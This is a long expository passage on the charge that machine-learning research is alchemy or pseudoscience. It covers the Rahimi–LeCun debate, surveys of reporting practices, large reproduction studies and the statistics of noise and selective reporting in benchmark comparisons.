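# Is machine-learning research pseudoscience? The methodological objections and their merits

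## The charge and the research it is aimed at

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its dominant form, deep learning, uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with millions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers called parameters. These networks recognise objects in pictures, translate between languages and hold conversations, and most critics of the field's methods agree that the networks do these things well. The dispute is about how researchers establish that one method is better than another, and whether they know why.

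The critics, many of whom work in machine learning, say that the field chases scores on standard tests, rarely tests hypotheses properly and explains its successes only after the fact. They usually call this alchemy. A few go further and call it pseudoscience, meaning work that has the outward form of science but fails its standards. The criticism is aimed at methodological research, meaning papers that propose a new way to build or train a network.

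### A typical paper

*Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* (Trosten, 2023) describes the storyline that most papers on new deep learning methods follow. The researchers present a method, evaluate it on a few well-known public datasets and report that it outperforms previously published methods on them, which makes it worth publishing.

Suppose a group wants a network that names tree species from photographs of leaves, and a university has published 60,000 such photographs, each labeled with the correct species. The group trains its network on 50,000 of them. During training, the network guesses a name, and a program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error. The other 10,000 photographs are the test set, which researchers use only for scoring. The photographs, the split and the scoring rule (here the percentage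 of correct names) together make up a benchmark, a fixed task on which anyone can rank methods. The best published score at a given time is called the state of the art.

The group's idea is to add a "gate", a small component that lets the network play down parts of a picture. With the gate, the network names 91.2% of the test photographs correctly. A table in the paper compares this with the scores of older or simpler methods, called baselines, the best of which reached 90.6%. The group therefore has a new state of the art, by a margin of 60 photographs in 10,000.

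The table shows little of what went into that margin. Before training, the group had to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters. Trying out different values is called tuning, and a group may try forty values for its own method while copying the baseline's score from an old paper. Each training run also involves random choices, above all the starting values of the parameters. A number called the seed determines these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different network, which might score 90.8%. The group could also run an ablation, which here means removing the gate, keeping everything else the same and training again. If the network scores 91.1% without the gate, the gate did almost nothing, and the gain came from something else, perhaps longer training.

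The group then explains that the method works because the gate helps the network ignore the background. This may well be true, but the table would look the same if the improvement came only from the added parameters or from more tuning. To test the explanation, the group could write down a prediction that the network with the gate will lose less accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds than the network without it, then paste the leaves onto such backgrounds and compare the two. Many papers offer an explanation like this without testing it, which Trosten counts among the field's questionable practices.

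### The alchemy speech and LeCun's answer

The best-known attack on this way of working is a speech that Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, gave in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences. He was accepting an award for an older paper he had written with Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley. In the speech, which Recht co-wrote, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy.

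In making the comparison, Rahimi conceded that alchemy worked, up to a point. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* recounts that alchemists discovered metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines. Machine-learning researchers have similarly built programs that beat human Go players and recognise voices. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and they kept believing it despite their practical successes. It took the Scientific Revolution to clear away two thousand years of alchemical theory. Rahimi was concerned about what people now build on machine-learning methods, and argued in the speech that systems that govern healthcare or shape public debate should rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

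In *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, published in *Science*, Hutson (2018) describes the charge that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and that they have no rigorous criteria for choosing one architecture (the overall layout of a network) over another. François Chollet, also at Google, gave the example of the learning rate, which researchers set by pet methods without understanding why one is better than another. Hutson separates this complaint from the more familiar one that AI results are hard to repeat. A second team could rerun the leaf experiment, get identical results, and still not know what the gate does.

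The remedies were also modest, and none required a general theory of deep learning. Rahimi recommended ablations and "sliced analysis", which means breaking down a score to see whether an improvement in one area makes another worse. Recht wanted the field to follow physics in reducing a problem to a toy version in which a simple experiment can rule out explanations.

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook and had helped to develop the neural networks in question, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding is good, but wrote that inventing new methods, and even new tricks, is also an important goal. In the history of technology, he argued, devices have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam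 engine before thermodynamics, and the airplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He attributed this to theorists, who are drawn to simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only when it has become practically important. He compared faulting the field for its missing theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later founded its theory.

LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous, and cited the field's history as evidence. Training a neural network means searching for parameter values that make the error small. The error surface is non-convex, meaning it can have many separate valleys, so nobody could prove that the search would end in a good one, but in practice it usually did. By LeCun's account, researchers still dropped neural networks, the better technology, for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs. LeCun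 compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing that the keys are elsewhere.

One theorist's blog post, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), agreed that a demand for proof should not hold up useful algorithms. But it argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find particular keys, does well to begin where the light is good and work outwards. Rahimi had replied within hours in a softer tone, asking only for "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun agreed that simple theorems would be welcome but doubted that neural networks would yield any, since even the motion of three bodies under gravity has no neat general solution.

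LeCun's answer addresses the theorems but not the experiments, which weakens his defence. The history of steam engines excuses a field for having no theory yet, but not for careless comparison. An engineer who has never heard of thermodynamics can still measure how much coal two engines burn for the same work, and can change one part at a time to find out which one saves coal. LeCun's argument is a strong reply to the demand for proofs, and the lost decade is a real harm to weigh against that demand, but his argument has little force against the demand for ablations.

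Both sides have returned to the comparison since. LeCun later described trial and error, confusion and overconfidence as a necessary adolescence that many sciences have gone through, and Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* (2021) largely endorsed this view. The column pointed out that historians now regard alchemy as a useful precursor of chemistry, though one that promised far more than it delivered. In 2023 the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected to LeCun's examples in an exchange with VentureBeat. He said that older engineering rested on natural science whose mechanisms people understood, so the builders of a dam know what a larger dam will need. This is reasonable for modern dams but not for steam engines, whose builders worked for generations before anyone wrote down the laws of thermodynamics.

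The label "alchemy" was still in use in 2026, when Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it needed to be used carefully. Medicine and neuroscience also work with incomplete accounts of their mechanisms, and nobody calls them alchemy. For Nguyen, the difference is in the kind of ignorance. A biologist can often assign a question to a level, such as the molecule or the cell, whereas it is frequently unclear whether a neural network's behaviour comes from single units, interactions between layers, the training procedure or the data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) sets out five lines of evidence that the missing theory is beginning to emerge.

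### Older complaints, and a stronger word

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had compared AI research to alchemy half a century before Rahimi, but to make a different point. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that AI researchers were mistaking early successes for progress towards a goal beyond their methods, like alchemists who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then went on for centuries trying to make gold. His forecast of what digital computers could do has held up badly. He classed translation between natural languages as out of their reach, and they now do it routinely. Such successes do not refute Rahimi's complaint, because it concerns what researchers understand about systems that work.

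A closer forerunner is *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), a funny paper by the AI researcher Drew McDermott about his field's bad habits. McDermott wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". One of the bad habits was the "wishful mnemonic", in which a programmer names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then believes, or lets others believe, that the program understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anybody could still be persuaded. Decades later the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed the habit among current fallacies about AI, as the note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) records. A group could make the same mistake with the gate in the leaf example by naming it the "background filter", which would write their explanation into the name. McDermott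 closed by granting that most AI workers were responsible people and that other fields probably had faults just as bad.

Twelve years later, in the editorial *Machine learning as an experimental science*, Langley (1988) called for more than a single run, test examples separate from the training examples, and comparison with a deliberately simple rival. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a program that always names that class scores 90%, so a learner that scores 91% is barely better. Langley also recommended "lesions", a term from neuroscience for what researchers now call ablations, and wrote that experiments are worthwhile only so far as they help explain how learning methods work and why they succeed or fail. Langley was less strict than today's critics about statistical tests, expecting them to be the exception because researchers control both the algorithm and, with artificial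 data, the environment. That reasoning applies poorly to deep learning, because its training runs vary with the seed and its data mostly come from the world.

Trosten's paper is the one that makes the charge of pseudoscience outright. Trosten argues that common habits of evaluation push parts of methodological research "over the edge from science to pseudoscience", and supports this with a small survey of papers and a philosopher's criteria for pseudoscience. (Philosophers call the problem of telling science from pseudoscience demarcation.) The claim covers only parts of the research, particularly the evaluation of methods, and Trosten accepts that work with these faults can still produce good results.

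Other critics use "pseudoscience" to mean the use of machine learning to revive discredited ideas in other fields. Their main example is physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) examines studies that claim to detect criminality, personality or sexual orientation in photographs. In one of them, a network classified men by sexual orientation with 81% accuracy and women with 71%, which the researchers took as support for a theory that prenatal hormones shape both face and orientation. Andrews and colleagues accept that such networks score well and have found real patterns, but deny that the patterns are evidence of what causes them. In another study, they report, every picture given as an example of autism showed a person with a chromosomal disorder, so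 a network could do well without detecting autism. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar accusation. These are serious objections to particular studies of people, but they are separate from the question of whether papers about new network designs are sound.

### Three objections

The charge against methodological research is really three objections, and any one of them could hold without the others.

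Critics of benchmark chasing complain that a higher score has become the purpose of research. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind told Hutson that a paper had a better chance of publication if its algorithm beat a benchmark than if it helped explain how the software works. The scores may also mislead. If hundreds of groups choose their next idea by looking at results on the same 10,000 leaves, their methods may come to fit the quirks of those photographs, which is called adaptive overfitting. A network trained on pictures from the web may have had the test photographs in its training data, which is called contamination. Or the score may not measure the ability that people think it does, which is a failure of construct validity. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows far more readily on grass than on a beach. But Nguyen also explains that the field values benchmarks because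 they replace a judge's impression with a number and let researchers keep only what helps. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how often the scores mislead, and by how much. If the ranking of methods stays the same on new photographs, chasing the benchmark has done less harm than the critics suppose.

Weak hypothesis testing is a problem with how researchers get from a table of results to a general claim. The claim that the gate improves leaf recognition may rest on one training run, on one dataset, against baselines that nobody tuned with equal care. Part of the problem is that exploratory research, which looks for hypotheses, gets confused with confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance. Nguyen observes that deep learning is mostly exploratory, with researchers starting from a baseline that works and trying things. A young field needs plenty of exploration,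 but it is a mistake to present the results as if they had passed a test. Sharing code and data makes a result reproducible, which means that another team can run them and get 91.2% again. Replicability is a stricter standard, which requires that a new experiment, with other photographs or a fresh implementation, lead to the same conclusion about the gate. Nguyen rates the field fairly high on sharing code and data, but notes that conclusions about which method is best often change when the experimental setting does.

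The objection closest to Rahimi's speech is that researchers explain their results after the fact. A group finds that the gate works, then thinks of a reason and publishes it. In the worst case, it writes the paper as though the reason had come first and the experiment had confirmed it, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). Several explanations usually fit the same result, and Nguyen remarks that researchers propose many of theirs after the event, without specifying and validating them beforehand. A late explanation can be correct, as thermodynamics was, which LeCun cites and which came after the engines it explained. But it needs to be tested on new results, and for the leaf network that means pasting the leaves onto new backgrounds and checking whether the gate still helps.

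## Surveys of papers and attempts to repeat results

Trosten bases the charge of pseudoscience on eight questionable practices. The two statistical ones are reporting a score without an estimate of its uncertainty and claiming an improvement without testing whether chance could account for it. Three are failures to disclose the code, details of the method, and details of the data, such as how the researchers divided it into training and test examples. Another is explaining why the method works without evidence, as the leaf group did with its gate. The last two are ignoring work from lesser-known laboratories and cherry-picking training runs, datasets, metrics or baselines to make the new method look best.

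To see how common these practices are, Trosten read ten papers from the 2016 to 2020 editions of CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision. Five were the most cited, and the other five were a random draw from the 200 most cited. None of the ten reported uncertainty or a significance test. Seven had open code. Missing details and unsupported explanations appeared 13 times out of a possible 30. One paper had no faults other than the two statistical ones.

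This is weak evidence against a whole field. Trosten was the only reader, and the ten papers all come from one subfield. They are also far from typical, since the most cited had more than 82,000 citations. Trosten speculates that ordinary papers are worse, which is plausible, but a sample of famous papers cannot show that. The survey also leaves out cherry-picking, probably the most serious of the eight practices, because published papers don't show discarded training runs.

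Some researchers defend the practices by arguing that comparisons are fair if everyone reports scores in the same way. Trosten replies that laboratories bend the rules to different degrees, so the comparisons are unfair. Trosten has more sympathy for the complaint that repeated training runs take time and money that most researchers lack, and concludes that institutions, companies, publishers and reviewers must all help fix the problem.

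### Larger counts

Larger surveys also find that papers omit significance tests. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated the evaluations in 769 papers on machine translation published from 2010 to 2020. A growing number of these papers used no significance test or human judges and drew their conclusions only from differences in BLEU, a score that measures how closely a program's wording overlaps with a human translation. Recent papers also tended to copy competing systems' scores from earlier work without confirming that the data and the scores were comparable.

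Copying BLEU scores is risky because they depend on settings that papers often leave out. Changing these settings can move the score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 points apart. This comparison comes from *Are We Learning Yet?* (2021), in which Liao, Taori and colleagues collected 107 papers criticising evaluation in particular subfields and sorted the faults into types. They separate internal validity (whether a comparison is sound on its own benchmark) from external validity (whether progress on the benchmark carries over to other problems). In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, one implementation of an algorithm earned an average reward of nearly 2,000 and another earned 500. In the image benchmark CIFAR-100, 10% of the test pictures had duplicates in the training set. Because the review drew on papers that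 set out to criticise, it can show that the same faults recur in many subfields, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

In *Measuring what Matters*, the largest recent survey, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) collected 445 papers from six leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Twenty-nine expert reviewers divided up the papers and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Both figures seem low for papers about measurement. On the 46 papers that were read twice, the reviewers' agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the percentages depend on who was reading. The 16% figure should depend on this less than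 most, since error bars are usually easy to spot.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, October 2026) is a census of 114 studies of AI systems that revise their own prompts, code or training. Ninety of them describe their systems as recursively self-improving, meaning that each improvement helps to produce the next. Of these 90, 60% tested the final system on tasks that had not been used to choose the changes, but only 22% reran the whole process at least twice and tested the results. Without such reruns, a large gain may be due to luck in a single run. Twenty-six studies claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved, but only four of them compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget. Independent human readers found lower rates in a random sample, with 45% using unseen tasks and 14% checking reruns.

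Researchers do much better at sharing code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues drew 100 empirical papers at random from the 2025 conference and found that 87 had released code. But when an AI system looked for the code behind the results it traced, it found all of that code for only eight papers. It also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that did something other than what the paper described. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 10% wrong or trivial, so most of the discrepancies are probably real. Missing code makes a result hard to check, but only running the experiment can show whether the result holds up.

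### Repeating results by hand

Researchers in this literature often call a fresh implementation a "reproduction" too, although it is a much harder test than rerunning existing code. In a study published in 2019, Edward Raff described trying over several years to reimplement the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code. He counted a paper as a success if at least 75% of its claims held, and succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* that the rate was 84% with the authors' help. If a method works once its authors have explained it, the problem was the paper's description rather than the method.

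In 2018, Odd Erik Gundersen and a colleague had estimated the figure for AI research at 26%, based on how well 400 conference papers documented their work, without running any experiments. For the 2024 study, Gundersen and colleagues chose 30 highly cited papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed new data or special hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the rest. An experiment passed if it gave the same output or led to the same conclusion as the original. A paper was a success if every experiment they completed passed, and a partial success if only some did.

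By these standards, six of the 22 papers succeeded and five partly succeeded. The standards are lenient. The team completed every experiment for only three papers, and one paper counts as at least partly reproduced on the basis of one experiment out of ten. Success was most clearly linked to shared code. The team fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), against five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). With so few papers, one more failure among the seven would have cut the 86% to 71%.

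### Reruns by the hundred

By 2026, AI agents (language models that can write and run programs on their own) had made it practical to rerun papers in bulk, and the first results looked bad. The lowest figures come from SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, and appeared in the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* ("OpenAI researcher: none of us read papers any more", 2026). SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, another of the field's main conferences. These were the top 0.7% of almost 24,000 submissions. SAI completed 105 reruns and reproduced more than 80% of the paper's claims in only eight of them. The median paper scored between 28% and 30%.

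SAI caused some of these failures itself. When it excluded experiments it never ran, stopped early or lacked the hardware for, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Other failures clearly came from the papers. One paper described a method that trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%.

A public contest in the same summer covered far more papers with less control. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and confirmed every claim in 266 of them, about 12%. It found at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and later review overturned some of the refutations.

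The contest's scoring rules help to explain its messy results. Hugging Face, which ran the contest, gave two points for fully reproducing or refuting a claim and one for a "toy-scale" attempt. One entry (JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*) concerned a paper on dividing a language model's work between a local device and the cloud. The participant gave ten mathematics problems to an unrelated commercial model and checked whether a second try helped. This test could not provide evidence for or against the paper, but the participant estimated that it would earn four points.

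*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) was stricter. For each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, it specified in advance the least demanding experiment that supported the central claim, the expected result and the allowed margin. An agent succeeded only if it obtained that result from an experiment it had run itself, and a separate language model checked the logs. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers that had released code, data and trained weights (the model's learned parameters). The best rate was 27% when the weights were unavailable and the agent had to train the model first, and 15% when the code was unavailable.

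The agents often gave up early, using on average 29% of the available computing time in failed attempts. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, it followed the procedure faithfully and still missed the target. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, the random seed, the hardware or the paper caused these failures, because nobody repeated the experiments by hand. They also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. The rates are therefore a better measure of how these agents performed than of how many papers are sound.

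### Separating bad papers from bad attempts

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the two in *ReproBridge*, because they had people repeat the results before the agents did. They took 36 papers with released code that ICML 2026 had singled out as "spotlights", and listed 1,463 scores from the main tables. Five people, working separately with help from coding agents, then measured each score again. They matched 70.3% of the published scores. For 12.5% the experiment ran but gave a different number, and for 12.7% missing files, broken software or faulty code stopped the attempt. The remaining 4% or so needed too much computing power or access that was restricted.

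Four AI models then attempted only the scores that people had already matched. They succeeded on average 76.4% of the time with the original code, and 92.6% when Wang and colleagues gave them repaired code, installation scripts and a written guide. Much of the apparent irreproducibility in the bulk reruns may therefore come from poorly packaged code, or from agents that could not work around it.

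Matching a published score does not show that a new method is better than the old ones, though. Wang and colleagues accepted a score if it lay within about three standard deviations (a measure of how much the five new measurements differ among themselves) of their average, or within 1% of that average if this was wider. Suppose that five reruns of the leaf network with its gate score 90.8%, 90.9%, 91.0%, 91.1% and 91.2%. The average is 91.0% and the 1% margin applies, so the accepted range is about 90.1% to 91.9%. Both the published 91.2% and the baseline's 90.6% fall within it. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the baselines either, so their 70.3% is only the share of scores that people could obtain again.

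A careful study of a single paper can show why its results fail to repeat. FairCLIP, a method published in 2024, was meant to make a medical image model both fairer and more accurate by adding a training penalty whenever the model's scores differed between demographic groups. In *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) found that the released code computed a different quantity from the one in the paper, and that the final model had been chosen using the test set. To check whether the mismatch alone explained the failure, they tested both the released code and a new version that followed the paper. The penalty did bring the groups' scores closer together, but neither version made the diagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease, fairer or more accurate, so the fault lies with the original paper.

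Such studies are slow and still rare. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began in 2018. Its *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for the year the challenge became an official part of NeurIPS.

### The reply from frictionless reproducibility

Outsiders can check an unusually large share of machine-learning research, and the field's defenders count this as its great strength. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), by the statistician David Donoho, credits the field's rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition on common tasks. A researcher can download a rival's work, run it within hours and start improving it, so anyone who tries to build on a method that does not work should soon notice. *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's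 blog, agrees that this makes sense and contrasts machine learning with social psychology, much of which it describes as "destroyed" by unreplicable research.

Ben Recht, who co-wrote the alchemy speech, contributed *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* to the published discussion of Donoho's article. Lorena Barba contributed *The Path to Frictionless Reproducibility Is Still Under Construction*, according to the list in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024).

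The reruns support both titles. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12, and each confirmed reproduction about $66, which very few laboratory sciences could match. But those attempts were aimed at the cheapest experiment that would suffice. Huxiu reports that SAI's median estimate for a complete rerun of an ICML oral paper was about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000 and one close to $2.2 million. Forty hours were too few for Gundersen and colleagues to finish most of their papers, so "within hours" is not a safe promise either. Donoho's defence is convincing for small experiments with well-packaged code, but much weaker for expensive ones, where a shared repository may go years without anybody running it in full.

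The owners of closed models keep the weights and training data secret and only let outsiders send in questions. Gundersen and colleagues warn that results about such models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, and that outsiders cannot investigate what causes an effect when they have neither the code nor the data. For instance, if a closed model answers a test question correctly, nobody outside the company can search its training data for the answer. Outsiders can repeat the questions only while the company keeps the same model available, and four of the papers that SAI examined relied on models that had since been withdrawn.

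The success rates above understate this problem because the studies mostly exclude papers that depend on closed models or services. Wang and colleagues dropped four of their 50 sampled papers for needing access to closed models, and Salunkhe and colleagues excluded 15 from their pool for depending on paid or closed services. Donoho treated the "supposed monopoly of big tech on AI research" as a worrying story spread by public relations. That may be fair to the large part of the field that works in the open, but a paper about a commercial chatbot is not frictionlessly reproducible when the system it studies is secret.

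### From bad practice to false results

The surveys show that some practices are very common, above all reporting scores without any measure of uncertainty. They do not show that a similar share of the results is false. All ten papers in Trosten's survey lacked a significance test, so its absence cannot be used to separate the sound results from the unsound ones. Small improvements reported without error bars may be noise, but large ones may still be real.

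Gundersen and colleagues recorded both the faults of each paper and whether they could reproduce it, which is unusual. In five papers the dataset available online did not match the one described, and all five attempts failed. Another four did not specify their random seeds, a well-known fault, yet the team reproduced all four at least in part. The numbers are tiny, and the comparison is not quite fair, because the team found this fault only in papers that had shared their code, and attempts to reproduce those mostly succeeded anyway. Still, the results are a reason not to treat every lapse in reporting as a sign of a false result.

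Conversely, a successful rerun can make a flawed result look sound. If the leaf group tuned its own network more carefully than the baseline, rerunning its code will only repeat the unfair comparison.

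## Statistical arguments about chance and selection

The leaf group's network beat the best baseline by 60 photographs in 10,000, and part of that margin may be luck. A different set of 10,000 photographs or a different random seed would have given a different margin. Critics with a background in statistics ask how large a margin luck alone could produce, and whether the researchers published the luckiest of several results.

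### How luck enters a score

The photographs in the test set are a sample of all the leaf photographs the network might be given, and a sample can happen to be easy or hard. The standard error measures how far a score typically strays from the true score for this reason. If a network gets a fraction p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% on 10,000 images, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. For 50% on 30 mathematics problems, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.09, or 9 points. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true one, so a model that solves 15 of the 30 problems might be able to solve anywhere from a third to two-thirds of similar problems.

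The formula treats every question as a separate draw, which is wrong for many language-model benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses the example of MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in Thai too, so the 2,500 questions contain less information than 2,500 unrelated ones. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it tripled.

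Training results vary with the random seed. Language models also generate each word of an answer partly at random, so the same trained model can get a different score each time it answers the same questions.

No formula accounts for the choice of datasets. Suppose a new method and an existing one are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on any of five datasets. The new method will score higher on at least one dataset 31 times in 32, and its authors can build the paper around that dataset. Running more seeds would not tell readers how the method performed on the datasets left out.

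### Testing a difference

Both scores in a comparison are uncertain. The leaf network's 91.2% has a standard error of 0.28 points, and the baseline's 90.6% has one of 0.29. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.41 points. The margin of 0.6 points is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. A significance test converts this into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two networks were equally good, which here is about 14%. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. If they stick to this rule, they will report a difference in only 5% of the cases where none exists, which is the test's error rate.

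The calculation ignores the fact that both networks were tested on the same photographs. A paired comparison uses only the photographs on which exactly one network was right. Suppose there are 400 of these, and the new network is right on 230 and the baseline on 170. The margin is still 60 photographs, but the standard error falls to 0.2 points and the p-value to about 0.3%. If the networks had instead disagreed on 1,600 photographs and split them 830 to 770, the standard error would be 0.4 points, almost the same as without pairing. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell these cases apart.

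For language models, pairing can greatly reduce the gap needed for a significant result. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, and researchers compare the totals from one run each, the models must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Pairing the results by question lowers this to 8 points, as does averaging over many answers to each question. Doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points. Wang also found that on most benchmarks, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(p(1 − p)/n). Readers can use this formula to check a published gap roughly. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, two models near 50% must differ by more than about 4.4 points for the result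 to be significant.

A paired test of this kind compares two trained networks, but the leaf group's claim is about two methods. To support it, the group has to train several networks with each method, using a new seed each time. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10 = 0.16 points. A gap of 0.6 points between two such averages is 2.7 times the standard error of their difference, which would be good evidence for the gate on this dataset.

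### The best of ten runs

All of this assumes that the group reports whatever it finds. Suppose that the gate does nothing, so the two methods are equally good, and that both methods' scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The group trains its own network ten times and compares the best score with a single run of the baseline. Each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the highest, and ten belong to the group, so the group wins with probability 10/11, or 91%. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the useless gate seems to add about 0.8 points. In 71% of such comparisons, the group's best score is at least 0.6 points above the baseline's mean, which was enough for a new state of the art.

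Part of the 0.8-point improvement may persist on new leaves, because a lucky seed can produce a network that is better at identifying trees. Someone who only wants to identify trees should keep that network. But the gate isn't responsible for this part of the improvement, because ten runs of the baseline would have produced an equally lucky network.

A significance test does not protect against lucky results if the group applies it only to its best run. With one run on each side, a gap of about 1.4 points is significant at the 5% level. Chance alone produces a gap that large in the group's favour 2.5% of the time, and in the baseline's favour another 2.5%. If the group reports the best of ten runs, the chance of such a gap in its favour rises to about 14%. The paper would still report a p-value below 5%, but the test's 5% error rate would no longer apply.

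In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2025) groups selective reporting of this kind with optional stopping, in which a researcher who finds nothing significant after ten trials goes on to twenty, then thirty, and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 5%. The probability of finding an effect rises as trials are added, and a researcher who continues long enough is certain to find one, even if none exists. Adding random seeds until a result becomes significant is the same mistake. Ben Recht, who was in the audience when Mayo presented this, asked what the rising figure was the probability of. Mayo answered that it is the probability that this procedure, including its stopping rule, yields a significant result by a given trial when no effect exists.

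Mayo objects only to some kinds of searching. Police who run a DNA sample through a whole database and find one match have good evidence, because the method rarely produces a false match. In the same way, a research group may try a hundred designs, provided that it then runs a fresh test on the best one and puts as much effort into improving the baseline.

No one knows how often researchers report the best of several runs. The machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, whom Andrew Gelman quotes in *Ways of knowing in computer science and statistics*, described it as ordinary practice. He said that researchers stop training early, adjust hyperparameters by hand and report only their best experiments, although they probably all know that this is wrong when testing a hypothesis. But one insider's testimony cannot replace a count, and without a count the best-of-ten example shows only how much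 selection could distort results.

### Measured noise and claimed gains

Researchers can measure how much chance affects benchmark scores. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues did so for five tasks in image recognition, language and biology in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). For each source of chance in training, they trained 200 times, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Scores varied most when they drew different examples for training and testing. Changing the network's starting values generally caused less than half as much variance (the square of the standard deviation), and repeating the search for hyperparameters caused about as much as changing the starting values. Groups that varied only the starting values, which was considered good practice at the time, therefore missed the largest source of variance.

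Bouthillier and colleagues then found that the average improvement listed on Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best published scores, was about two standard deviations of a single method's score. Because both methods' scores vary, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large. Two equally good methods would therefore produce a gap this big in favour of the newer one about 8% of the time.

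In simulations based on their measurements, comparisons of single runs wrongly showed an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones. The effect on the literature depends on how many new ideas are real improvements. If ten in a hundred are, such comparisons would pick out two or three of them, along with nine of the ninety others. Gaël Varoquaux, one of the paper's authors, has also pointed to a contest on classifying lung cancer, with at most 1,000 test cases, where the improvements among the top entries were smaller than the noise.

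Language-model researchers later ran into the same problem with much smaller tests. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested models that other groups had trained to be better at mathematics. Several groups had started from the same small model, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and tried to improve it by reinforcement learning. One test, AIME'24, has 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. The random seeds in this study control how a finished model answers, so the results exclude chance variation from training.

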